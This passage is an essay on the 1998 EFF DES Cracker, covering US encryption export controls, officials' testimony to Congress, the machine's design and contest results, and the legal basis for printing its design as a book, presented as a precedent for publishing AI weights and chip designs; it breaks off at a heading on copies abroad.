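# The EFF DES Cracker Book as a Precedent for Publishing AI Model Weights and Chip Designs

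## What are export controls, and what did they forbid cryptographers to publish in the 1990s?

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, built a machine that broke the US government's standard cipher, then published the full design, including the software, as a printed book. Export rules at the time required a government licence to send encryption source code out of the United States on a floppy disk, but not in a printed book. Later versions of those rules govern AI technology today, so the case is an obvious place to look for a precedent for publishing an AI model's weights or a chip's design.

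An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The United States has two main sets. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, and keeps the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses, and keeps the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the Commerce list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines, together with the destination, the buyer and the intended use, whether an exporter needs a licence. The Commerce office in charge was called the Bureau of Export Administration in the 1990s and is now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*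 (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced semiconductors going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

The list an item was on determined which department licensed its export and under what rules. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions licence and refuse one on very general grounds, and no court would review the refusal. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent, and its refusals could be reviewed in court.

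### Source code, object code, VHDL and weights

Source code is the text of a program as people write and read it. A compiler translates it into object code, which a computer can run but a person can barely read and cannot easily change. VHDL is a language engineers use to describe what a chip's circuits do. It looks like source code, but the tools that process it produce a circuit instead of a program. Model weights are numbers set by training rather than written by a person, and a large AI model has billions of them. Together with the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), they make up the working model. An engineer can learn how a program or chip works by reading its source code or VHDL, but it is much harder to learn how a model works from a printout of its weights.

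### What counts as an export

The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), the current general definition, covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also covers the release of controlled technology or source code, but not object code, to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a colleague on a work visa is deemed to have exported it to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

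The Congressional Research Service briefing *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the munitions rules treated disclosing encryption software or technical data to a foreign person as an export. A cryptographer who discussed new work at an American conference with foreigners in the room, or on a computer network with foreign participants, could therefore face penalties under an arms-export law.

When control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, encryption software got its own definition of "export". The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) dropped the ordinary deemed-export wording for this software and instead counted domestic transfers to a foreign embassy or affiliate as exports. Know-how about encryption stayed under the ordinary definition. Under the new rule, making encryption software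 available on a website, file server or bulletin board that people abroad could reach was also an export, even if nobody abroad downloaded it.

A person who posted such a file could avoid this only if the server confirmed that every machine requesting it had an address in the United States, warned each recipient about the export rules, and collected an acknowledgement, or if the Bureau approved some other arrangement in writing. A company could perhaps meet these requirements, but for a professor with a home page they came close to a ban on posting. The definition survives almost word for word in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, although it no longer covers published source code that meets certain conditions.

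### Keys, and the Data Encryption Standard

Much of the export control regime depended on the length of a cipher's key. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits (ones and zeros) that sender and receiver both hold. An attacker who knows the cipher but lacks the key can always try keys one after another until readable text comes out. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to search.

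The doubling adds up quickly. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, which is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. A machine that could run through all the 40-bit keys in one second would need a little over 18 hours for the 56-bit ones. For 128-bit keys it would need something like 10¹⁹ years. (On average the attacker hits the right key about halfway through, which changes none of the comparisons.)

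The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher with a 56-bit key. IBM designed it in the 1970s, and the government adopted it in 1977 as the federal standard for protecting unclassified data. The key length was controversial from the start. The Congressional Research Service recounts that IBM had finished a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971, and that it reportedly offered the government the 56-bit version after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the design had no statistical or mathematical weakness. Critics replied that the agency had a conflict of interest, because manufacturers would build DES into equipment for sale abroad and the NSA was unlikely to want foreign banks to have a cipher it could not break.

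The mathematics of DES held up well. Researchers found shortcuts in the early 1990s, but these needed impractical amounts of text encrypted under the same key, so trying every key was still the obvious method for a real attacker. Meanwhile, DES spread into industry and international standards. According to *Cracking DES*, EFF's web page for its book, people generally believed by 1998 that it was the most widely used general-purpose cipher in the world.

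### Encryption as a munition

US law classed most encryption as a weapon until the end of 1996. The ITAR covered equipment, chips and software that could keep information secret. It also covered "technical data", which included information about cryptography that nobody had yet built into a product. Before 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department.

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong cryptography; intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run but wanted to slow the loss. The other was to watch and influence the commercial market. Any American firm that hoped to sell encryption abroad had to explain its product to the government in detail, and what the government would approve affected what firms sold.

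The State Department gradually loosened its controls. In 1990 it gave up control of products that only checked passwords or detected tampering and did not keep data secret. The important change was a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. It let mass-market software move to the less restrictive Commerce list if the software used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key and users could not alter the encryption. To check a product, the State Department sent the company a random key and some test data. The company encrypted the data with the product, and the result had to match the known answer. Stronger products, including those using DES, could be exported to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American firms, but generally not to ordinary foreign customers.

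Even when a product did move to the Commerce list, usually only its object code moved. The source code generally stayed on the munitions list because a buyer could modify it more easily, for example by raising a 40-bit key limit.

### The move to the Commerce Department

The Clinton administration announced a new encryption policy on 1 October 1996, and on 15 November the president ordered control of civilian encryption exports transferred to the Commerce Department. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and the market's value to the American economy. The transfer took effect on 30 December. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all cryptography except military cryptography from the munitions list, but the department said the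 removed items would still be controlled.

When encryption products were transferred to the Commerce list, much of what made that list less burdensome did not apply to them. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the executive order behind the transfer, exempted them from the provisions that required Commerce to consider foreign competitors' products. It also gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports. The order directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and disregard any informational value, so that the software would not count as "technology", the term for technical information in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

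The new rules then sorted products largely by key length and by whether the government could get at the key.

| Item, from 30 December 1996 | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software with a 40-bit key, as object code | A one-time review, in as little as seven days |
| Products with a 56-bit key, DES included, and no key recovery | A one-time review and an approved plan to develop or market key recovery, with renewal every six months until the end of 1998 |
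| Products with key recovery, whatever the key length | A one-time review and, in time, an approved holder for the keys; no exports to seven countries, among them Iran and Cuba |
| Other encryption products, and source code on disk or online | In general a licence, case by case, for every country except Canada |
| Source code in a printed book | Nothing |

Under key recovery, earlier called key escrow, someone other than the user keeps a way to unlock the user's messages so that officials with legal authority can read them. The government decided in August 1995 to relax export controls on such products, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Licensing of Key Escrow Encryption Equipment and Software* (1996) made that decision a rule two weeks before the general transfer. The later rule set strict criteria. The encryption had to stay switched off until officials could obtain the key without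 the user's cooperation or knowledge. The encrypted output had to name the "key recovery agent" who held the key and include enough information for the agent to find it. The product also had to resist attempts to disable any of these features.

A manufacturer could export 56-bit products, the strength of DES, without key recovery if it committed to producing key recovery products later. Senior management had to send the Bureau of Export Administration a letter with benchmarks and milestones, and the company had to report progress every six months to keep its permission. The Bureau presented this as a transition that would let trade continue while industry built a worldwide system for holding keys. But if 56-bit DES was dangerous in foreign hands, a plan to market some other product did not make it safer. The permission looks more like leverage over what companies would build next than a security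 measure.

EFF argued that key recovery let third parties read messages not meant for them, and that the products firms could export without key recovery were too weak to trust. It also argued that the limits affected Americans, because companies did not want to pay to make separate versions for export and domestic sale. The government dropped the key-recovery condition on 56-bit products in 1998 and most of the remaining limits over the next two years.

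### What a cryptographer could still publish

The EAR did not cover software or information that was available to the public free or for the cost of copying, and similar exclusions protected university research and teaching. The December 1996 rule removed encryption software from all these exclusions, so an encryption program remained subject to control even if anyone in the world could already download it.

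The exception applied to software, while published information about encryption remained exempt, so a cryptographer could print the mathematics of a new cipher in a journal, or describe it step by step on a web page, without a licence. Teaching was mostly safe too. A new provision forbade Americans to give foreigners technical assistance with the intent of helping them develop or manufacture encryption products abroad. But the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that teaching or discussing cryptography would not by itself prove that intent, even with foreigners present.

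Without a licence, a cryptographer could not put a working encryption program online or mail it abroad on a disk. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, a guide for open-source developers, found that even after the first relaxations there was essentially no legal way to export encryption source code in electronic form. Every exception for encryption software depended on a limited key length or a working key-recovery feature, and anyone with the source code could remove either one. The 1996 rule let companies apply to release source code after a review, but applicants had to state whether they had deleted the encryption from the code or hidden it in object code.

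The control list also covered codebreaking. ECCN 5A002, the entry for encryption hardware, included equipment designed "to perform cryptanalytic functions", and 5D002, the corresponding entry for software, included programs specially designed for developing or producing such equipment. A machine for cracking DES, and the files an engineer could use to build one, fell within the subject matter of these controls, as ciphers did.

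### The constitutional tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press, so requiring a licence to post a text file may violate it. Courts use a few standard tests to decide whether such a restriction is constitutional.

A prior restraint is a government ban or licence requirement that applies before something is published. Courts presume it unconstitutional because it lets an official stop speech before anyone has shown that the speech does harm. A licensing scheme can be constitutional only with the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, any restraint must last only for a specified period, courts must review it quickly, and the censor must be the one to go to court and bear the burden of proof.

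For other restrictions the outcome depends heavily on what the rule is aimed at. If the government restricts speech because of what it says, courts apply strict scrutiny: the government must show a compelling interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it, and it usually loses. If the rule is aimed at what the speech does, and burdens expression only as a side effect, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. The standard version comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It has four parts:

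1. The rule is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further that interest.

The phrase "functional capacity" in Clinton's order fits the third part closely. If officials control encryption software only because it encrypts, and not because of the ideas a reader could learn from it, the government can say it is regulating a device and ask for the easier test. A cryptographer could reply that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to post it means requiring a licence to speak.

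## What did the EFF DES cracker do, and what did it prove?

Under the December 1996 rules, a company could export products that used DES if it promised to build key recovery later. The value of this permission depended on how hard DES was to crack. In 1997 and 1998, senior officials told Congress that cracking a single DES message took thousands of computers and several months. EFF's estimates were far lower, and it built a machine to show who was right.

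### What officials told Congress

On 26 June 1997 the House International Relations Committee held a closed hearing on a bill to end export controls on encryption. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, said that thousands of computers might decrypt one message in four months, which would be no use in a kidnapping. William Crowell, the deputy director of the NSA, said that law enforcement had no "brute force" solution, meaning that it could not simply try every key. He said that volunteers on the Internet had just cracked a DES message using 78,000 computers for 96 days, and that the same effort would have taken 7,000 years with a 64-bit key.

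EFF reports that the committee then replaced the bill with a substitute meant to do the opposite. A censored transcript came out about a month later. According to Cypherpunks' *HIR_hear Crypto Hearing Transcript* (1997), a mailing-list post, activists digitised its 64 pages and offered to e-mail them to anyone who asked.

Crowell's figure of 7,000 years does not follow from his other numbers. Eight extra bits make a search 256 times as long, and 256 times 96 days is about 67 years. He repeated the 7,000-year figure when Freeh asked how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need.

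Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in March 1998. In *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, Litt (1998) put the effort at 14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months, apparently for the same volunteer project, counted differently. He said the FBI had no such resources, "let alone the Jefferson City Police Department". He also argued that lengthening a key is far easier than adding computing power, and that 128-bit keys were already becoming common. Schneier's cryptography newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (1998), quotes Litt using the 14,000-computer figure again that June.

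### Wiener's paper design

All these estimates assumed ordinary computers, which are poorly suited to DES. Much of DES consists of rearranging bits, which takes many instructions on a general-purpose processor but only crossed wires on a custom chip.

In *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993), Michael Wiener, a researcher at the Canadian telecommunications laboratory Bell-Northern Research, designed a key-search chip down to its individual logic gates. DES puts each block of text through 16 rounds of scrambling. Wiener gave each round its own circuitry, so that keys moved through the chip as if on an assembly line and one finished every clock cycle. The chip would test 50 million keys a second and would cost $10.50 to make. A workstation of the time tested 20,000 keys a second, so one chip could do the work of 2,500 workstations.

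A machine with 57,600 of these chips would cost about $1 million, plus about $500,000 for development, and would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. Wiener did not plan to build one. He published the details because earlier claims about the cost of cracking DES had been impossible to check.

Wiener (1997), in *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, cut the average search time for a $1 million machine to 35 minutes. Twenty-one of the updated chips would match the volunteer network that Crowell had described. Wiener worried that the volunteers' success had left the false impression that nobody could do much better than a huge collection of ordinary computers. Litt's testimony gave the Senate that impression a few months later.

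Freeh's question about the Cray shows how large the error was. Leaving aside the design cost, if he had spent the $3 million on Wiener's updated chips, he could have found a DES key in about 12 minutes on average. A 64-bit key for an equally fast cipher would have taken about two days.

### How the machine worked

EFF started its project in 1997. It originally planned to use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but never got access to enough of them. So it turned to Paul Kocher, a cryptographer whose firm, Cryptography Research, had worked with designers who could make custom chips cheaply in batches of a few thousand.

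John Gilmore, one of EFF's founders, managed the project. Kocher led the architecture and software work, and Advanced Wireless Technologies designed and built the hardware. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time. They budgeted about $210,000, with $80,000 for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. The control software took a few weeks of volunteer work. Old Sun workstation cabinets housed the boards. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* puts the final cost well under $250,000; Schneier says $220,000.

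The machine was an ordinary PC connected to a large array of identical custom chips. Each chip held 24 search units, small circuits that each worked through their own range of keys. A search unit did the following:

1. It decrypted an eight-byte block of the secret message with the key it was testing.
2. It checked whether every byte of the result looked plausible, for example whether all eight were letters, digits or common punctuation.
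3. If any byte did not, it moved on to the next key.
4. If all of them did, it decrypted a second block with the same key and checked that too.
5. If both blocks passed, it stopped and waited for the PC to examine the key.

The search units only had to reject nearly all the wrong keys and leave the rest for a PC to check. Decrypting with a wrong key gives more or less random bytes. If 69 of the 256 possible byte values count as plausible, a random byte passes about a quarter of the time, and eight in a row pass about once in 65,536 tries. Decrypting a second block cuts the number of surviving keys by the same factor. That leaves about 17 million of the 72 quadrillion keys, few enough for a 1998 PC to check.

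This sieve also made the machine more practical than Wiener's. His basic design needed part of the original message to compare against, while EFF's could work from a guess about what kind of text the message contained. EFF reports that in tests Bruce Schneier set, the machine found the keys to encrypted Excel, Word and e-mail files when the team knew only which program had made each file.

### How fast it was

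The chips ran at 40 MHz, or 40 million clock ticks a second, and a search unit took 16 ticks to test a key, so each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second. The other speeds are multiples of this one. The last column gives the time to try half of all the keys.

| Part | Contents | Keys per second | Average time to find a DES key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search unit | One DES circuit | 2.5 million | About 457 years |
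| Chip | 24 search units | 60 million | About 19 years |
| Board | 64 chips | 3.84 billion | 109 days |
| Planned machine | 24 boards (1,536 chips) | 92 billion | 4.5 days |

EFF's chips were modest, testing only slightly more keys a second than the chip Wiener designed in 1993. EFF's machine was about four times slower than his per dollar of hardware, though his prices assumed an order of at least 10,000 chips. EFF wrote that there was "nothing revolutionary" in its machine, and that someone could have built a slower or more expensive version five or ten years earlier.

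Accounts differ on how many chips the machine had. EFF's book gives the planned number, 1,536, because the team had tested single chips but had not assembled the whole machine when the book went to press. In the July 1998 contest, the team started with 26 boards and added a 27th, for a total of 1,728 chips. CBS News' *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*, an Associated Press report from that week, also gives 27 boards of 64 chips. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, Cryptography Research's account, gives 27 boards and "over 1800" chips. Those figures conflict, but a photo caption on the same page mentions 29 boards, which would hold 1,856 chips. Most likely the team kept adding boards and the page mixes figures from different dates.

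Even with the extra boards, the machine's final speed was 92.6 billion keys a second, almost exactly the design figure. Twenty-seven boards should have had 41,472 search units, but only 37,050 were running when the contest ended. EFF acknowledged that its first batch of chips had fabrication defects, which made the machine up to three times slower on some problems. These defects probably explain why the other units were not running.

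### The contests

RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption and opposed the export limits, ran contests to show how weak DES was. In each contest, it published a message encrypted with DES and paid whoever found the key, with a larger prize for a faster answer. Crowell's volunteers won the first contest in 1997. In February 1998 distributed.net, another network of volunteers lending their computers' idle time, won the next one in 39 days (EFF later gave the figure as 41).

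EFF first tried its machine on a problem from Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T. He had asked for a DES key that turned a block of one repeated byte into another such block. The machine found one, and nobody could have leaked the answer to EFF because Blaze did not know of any such key.

EFF then entered the machine in RSA's July 1998 contest. It started at 9 a.m. on Monday, July 13, and found the key 56 hours later, just after 5 p.m. on Wednesday. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." EFF calculated that the machine had tested an average of 88.8 billion keys a second and covered 24.8% of the possible keys.

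EFF was lucky to find the key in 56 hours. A typical search would have taken about twice as long, and the worst case about nine days. Comparing the 56 hours with distributed.net's 39 days also overstates the machine's speed. It found the key about 17 times sooner, but it searched less than three times as fast as distributed.net's network at its peak of 34 billion keys a second.

In January 1999 EFF and distributed.net entered the next contest together, using the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs. They found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes and were testing 245 billion keys a second at the end (EFF, 1999). According to EFF's notice, forwarded to a mailing list as *DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins* (Schear, 1999), the machine found the winning key and provided a little over a third of the combined speed. They were lucky again, as Tech Monitor reported that they had searched only 24% of the keys.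 At 245 billion keys a second, an average search would take about 41 hours.

### What the result proved

The machine proved that a part-time team with less than $250,000 could crack a DES-encrypted message in under a week. Cryptographers already believed this. Schneier wrote that none of it was technically new, and that the news was how long the government had denied such machines were possible. EFF thought Wiener's paper should have been enough to convince people, but companies were still installing DES and members of Congress still accepted the officials' assurances. A working machine was harder to ignore, and Kawika Daguio of the American Bankers Association told the Associated Press that bank chief executives all over the country were calling their security officers and that some people "got woke up".

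A single machine also posed a different threat from a network of volunteers, because a few cabinets of circuit boards could sit in a locked room and be used in secret. Whitfield Diffie, the co-inventor of public-key cryptography, pointed out in EFF's press release that nobody can hide a vast Internet collaboration or, therefore, use one against real secret messages.

Further machines would be cheaper because the design work was done, and Schneier estimated that a second would cost about $50,000. Rocke Verser, who had led the 1997 volunteers, told the Associated Press that such hardware was within reach of organised crime and terrorists. EFF expected that some small countries and criminal organisations would probably build or buy a few machines after reading its book. General-purpose hardware eventually caught up. In a 2023 comment on ScienceBlogs' *A DES challenge inspired by a conversation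 with Whitfield Diffie* (2019), a reader reported solving a DES puzzle in about 27 hours with $40 of rented computing, apparently without searching every key.

The contests did not test longer keys. At the speed of EFF's machine, a 64-bit key would take a little over three years to find on average, and 128-bit keys were still far too long to crack, even with a thousand times EFF's budget.

EFF's chips could run only DES, so they provided no direct evidence about other ciphers. But the attack exploited DES's short key rather than a flaw in the cipher, so engineers could build similar chips for any cipher with a key that short. Chips as fast as EFF's would need about six seconds to find an exportable 40-bit key. EFF did not demonstrate this, but the calculation is hard to dispute.

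EFF also claimed to have proved that the officials were "either Lying or incompetent", which goes too far. Crowell's statement was about law enforcement, and the censors blacked out the passage that followed it, so the published transcript does not show what he told the committee about the NSA's own abilities. Freeh wanted answers fast enough to help in a kidnapping, and 4.5 days is too slow. It is fair to accuse the officials of giving Congress a badly misleading estimate when a detailed and much lower one had been in print since 1993, but the public record does not show whether they knew better.

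The machine did not refute Litt's argument about key length. A DES cracker helps the police only while suspects use DES, and EFF was telling everyone to switch to triple-DES, which runs the cipher three times with three different keys and has far too many possible keys to search this way. Anyone who took that advice made their messages harder for the FBI to read, which was the outcome Freeh and Litt had warned about.

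## Why was the design printed on paper, and what made that lawful?

In July 1998 EFF published the complete design of its machine as a 272-page book, *Cracking DES*, so that other engineers could check the machine and build their own. EFF put most of its publications on the web and would have preferred to do the same with this one, but the export rules required a licence to post the software online and did not require one to print it.

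### What was in the book

The technical publisher O'Reilly & Associates distributed the book for $29.95. In a 1998 press release, *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption Standard*, O'Reilly promised researchers enough data "to fully reproduce, validate, or improve EFF's design". Robert Bruen, who reviewed the book, counted about 150 pages of code and 15 pages of circuit diagrams, and noted that it identified the hardware by part number and vendor. He wrote that a reader who wanted to build the machine still needed only the $210,000.

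The technical chapters began with two specifications, one by Paul Kocher for programmers and one by Advanced Wireless Technologies for hardware designers. Next came the C program that ran on the PC and controlled the machine, and the VHDL code that described the custom chip. Another C program simulated the chip so that engineers could study how it worked and generate test data for checking manufactured chips. The last technical chapter had schematics for the circuit boards and the changes to the old Sun cabinets. The rest of the book covered the politics and history of DES cracking and contained three research papers by other people, including Wiener's 1997 update.

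EFF put its own material in the public domain, with the words "No rights reserved" on the copyright page. Anyone could copy the listings, change them or build a product from them without paying or asking. All three research papers and a few pages of utility code stayed under copyright, although readers could copy Wiener's paper and the utility code for free. Putting the design in the public domain did not make it legal to post, because only the government could waive the export rules.

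EFF formatted the listings so that readers could scan them back into a computer, and it printed "Scan This Book!" on the cover.

### EFF's account of the paper exception

In "The Paper Publishing Exception", a section of the book's fourth chapter, EFF explains why it could print the design but not post it online. According to EFF, from the 1970s to the early 1990s the NSA threatened people with prosecution for publishing certain scientific papers or putting them in libraries. The NSA also ran a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers before publication. After cryptographers sued, officials realised that they were more likely to lose the export controls altogether if they kept censoring books.

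EFF wrote that "judges understand books." It thought the government might confuse a few judges about floppy disks and the Internet, but that the government probably couldn't persuade them it had the power to punish someone for putting ink on paper.

EFF was not neutral, since it was sponsoring one of the lawsuits (Daniel Bernstein's), and its chronology is slightly oversimplified. The State Department had already cleared a book full of encryption code in March 1994, before anyone had sued over the export of source code. First Amendment concerns went back further. In 1978 a federal appeals court read the munitions rules on technical data narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, and the State Department adopted that reading in 1984. The lawsuits therefore cannot be the origin of the exception for books, though they may explain why the government put it in writing.

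### Karn's book and Karn's disk

In 1994 the State Department cleared *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed source code for a number of ciphers in Part Five. Phil Karn, an engineer, had asked the department on 12 February whether the book was subject to its controls. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996), the court opinion in the case that followed, records that the department answered in less than three weeks that it was not. The department added that its answer did not cover two disks that Schneier offered to readers separately.

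A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the code from Part Five. This time the department ruled that the disk was a "defense article" on the munitions list. According to EFF's archive of the correspondence, the department reasoned that the disk was not an exact copy of the book, since each listing was in its own file and could be "easily compiled into an executable subroutine". Karn appealed twice within the department, lost the second appeal in June 1995, and sued that September.

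Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that the arms-export statute barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list, leaving only Karn's constitutional claims. Richey assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code and the programmer's comments in it. He then applied the *O'Brien* test, which is easier for the government to meet, because the government controlled the disk for what it would help foreigners do, not for the ideas in it.

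Richey's evidence for the government's interest was a sworn statement by William Crowell of the NSA, who gave Congress the 7,000-year figure a year later. Crowell said the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States. Karn replied that the ciphers on his disk were either already available abroad or weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey declined to look into this because he regarded it as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and not a matter for a court.

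Karn also argued that it was irrational to control the disk but not the book. Under the very lenient test for this claim, the government needed only a reasonable fit between its purpose and its method. Karn had conceded that encrypting something took more time and effort with the printed code than with the disk, and Richey found that this difference met the test.

Leaving the book unrestricted probably helped the government keep control of the disk. Richey found that the rule restricted speech no more than the *O'Brien* test allows, partly because Karn could not point to any barrier to spreading information about cryptography by other means. The government would have had much more difficulty arguing this if it had banned the book too. So EFF's theory about why officials left books alone makes sense as legal strategy, even if the practice began before the lawsuits.

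An appeals court sent Karn's case back in January 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, without deciding the constitutional question. Karn then asked Commerce to classify the same disk. James Lewis replied for the department in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997) that the disk needed an export licence but printed source code did not.

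Karn appealed again, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Appeal of Commodity Classification G007075* (1997) contains the government's fullest defence of the distinction between disk and paper. William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of export controls, wrote that a computer could compile the code on the disk in seconds, whereas someone starting from paper had to type or scan it and then find the mistakes, including any in the printed text. He concluded that the disk could "more readily and easily facilitate the spread of an encryption capability abroad".

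This is a reasonable point about convenience, but some of the code seems to have had little bearing on national security. Besides DES, the controlled programs on Karn's disk included Enigma, the German cipher of the Second World War, and the Vigenère cipher, which people worked by hand in the sixteenth century.

### The printed-matter rule

The exception for books was already in the regulations when Lewis and Reinsch wrote their letters. Section 734.3 of the EAR lists items the regulations do not cover. Its paragraph on printed matter, found in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2001), exempts books, newspapers, maps, sheet music and children's painting books. Under a note that the Bureau of Export Administration added in December 1996, a printed book or other printed material containing encryption source code "is not itself subject to the EAR", while the same code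 on a disk or CD-ROM is.

The word "itself" limited the exemption to the printed copy, so an American who typed the code back into a computer had a controlled file and needed a licence to send it abroad.

In the explanation it published with the rule, the Bureau wrote that the administration was still reviewing whether to control "scannable" code in printed form, and that it "reserves the option to impose export controls" on such code. This warning was not part of the regulation and did not forbid anything, but the government could have acted on it quickly. The Bureau had put the December rule into force without asking for comments first, on the ground that the rule concerned military and foreign affairs, and it could presumably have amended the rule in the same way.

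Karn noticed the reservation within a month. In a mailing-list message titled *Machine readable form*, Karn (1997) told other cryptographers that anything on paper was now "kosher for export". But he warned that if they were "really overt about it", they might "goad the government" into trying to control print as well. He thought that "could prove most interesting", presumably because a ban on a book would have been easier to challenge in court.

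Others soon did this openly. In 1997 Philip Zimmermann's company sold the source code for a new version of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), his widely used e-mail encryption program, as a set of printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the books and released an international edition. The company also published a book of software tools for printing and scanning source code, which EFF used when it printed its own listings a year later.

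The government never used its option against any of these books, as far as the public record shows. The note was still in the regulations, unchanged, on 1 January 2001.

### What the book's legality rested on

The printed-matter rule does not mention the First Amendment. The official reason for the distinction was the practical one that Reinsch gave, but it does not fully explain the rule. If officials cared only about how easily a foreigner could get working code, they had good grounds to control listings designed for scanning. They wrote a reservation about this problem, yet left such listings alone. The most likely explanation is that they did not want to defend in court a licence requirement for books, which would have been a prior restraint in its most familiar form. Karn's lawyers told the court that the Justice Department was claiming the power to control the book too, and had chosen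 not to use it.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the government could have stopped EFF from publishing *Cracking DES*, and nobody is known to have tried to stop it. Judge Richey expressly declined to say whether the government could control *Applied Cryptography*, because the State Department had regulated only the disk. The suits by Bernstein and by Peter Junger, a law professor, concerned their own programs and teaching materials.

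The book is a weaker precedent than it looks because EFF was free to publish only because of one note in a regulation, and the agency that wrote the note could have withdrawn it. EFF might well have won the lawsuit that would have followed, but that lawsuit never happened.

### Which parts needed the paper

O'Reilly's press release said the book appeared only in print because export controls "make it a crime to publish such information on the Internet", but this overstated the controls. Under the December 1996 rule, the exemption for published material excluded only encryption *software*, listed in entry 5D002 of the control list. Published technical information about encryption equipment, listed in entry 5E002, stayed exempt.

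So a large part of the book did not need to be on paper. The table is an interpretation based on the most natural reading of the 1996 text, and no official ruling on any of these chapters is known.

| Part of the book | Probable category in 1998 | Could EFF have posted it without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, history and research papers | Published information | Yes |
| Specifications for the machine and chip | Technical information | Probably |
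| Board schematics | Technical information | Probably |
| C program that controlled the machine | Encryption software | Probably not |
| C program that simulated the chip | Encryption software | Probably not |
| VHDL code for the chip | Unclear | Unclear |

The software entry closely fits the two C programs. It covered software specially designed for the "use" of codebreaking equipment, which describes the control program, and software "simulating the functions" of such equipment, which describes the simulator.

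The VHDL is harder to classify. Engineers can run it in a simulator before they make a chip, so an official could have called it software. However, the Bureau of Export Administration defined encryption source code as a precise set of "operating instructions to a computer" that performs encryption once compiled. VHDL describes a circuit for someone to manufacture, like a very detailed schematic. If it was technical information rather than software, EFF could have posted the design of the chip, the machine's main component, and kept only the two C programs on paper.

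The special encryption controls may not have covered even the C programs. Only software under those controls stayed restricted after publication, and the Bureau justified them by the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information". EFF's software was for breaking encryption. Crowell's argument in the Karn case does not apply to it either, because a DES cracker would not help a foreign government hide its own messages from the NSA. But the entry explicitly named codebreaking equipment, and the programs contained the cipher, because testing a DES key means running DES. EFF would have taken a serious risk by relying on the argument that its programs were not covered.

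It could not have predicted the answer with much confidence, because the Bureau's classifications were erratic. Junger (1997), in *Developments in the Junger suit*, reports that his lawyers submitted a batch of small programs. Three of them implemented the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. The Bureau decided, without giving a reason, that these three were not subject to the encryption licensing rules. But it controlled a three-line program in the same batch that implemented RSA, a standard public-key cipher. When the lawyers asked about all programs that used a given method, the Bureau replied that it could not give a single answer.

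The first people to put the book online treated the code differently from the text. John Young, who ran an online document archive from New York, began posting chapters on 31 July 1998, starting with the text, including both specifications, and then adding the research papers. *Cracking DES 9-12* (Young, 1998), his mailing-list announcement of the papers, included the remark "No prohibited code, yet." He never put the three chapters of code listings on his own site. According to the log on his copy of EFF's book, he linked to them on a foreign server instead. He also linked to a foreign copy of the schematics, but this is weak evidence of their legal status, since he had offered from the start to link to any chapter that someone else had scanned.

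### Copies abroad

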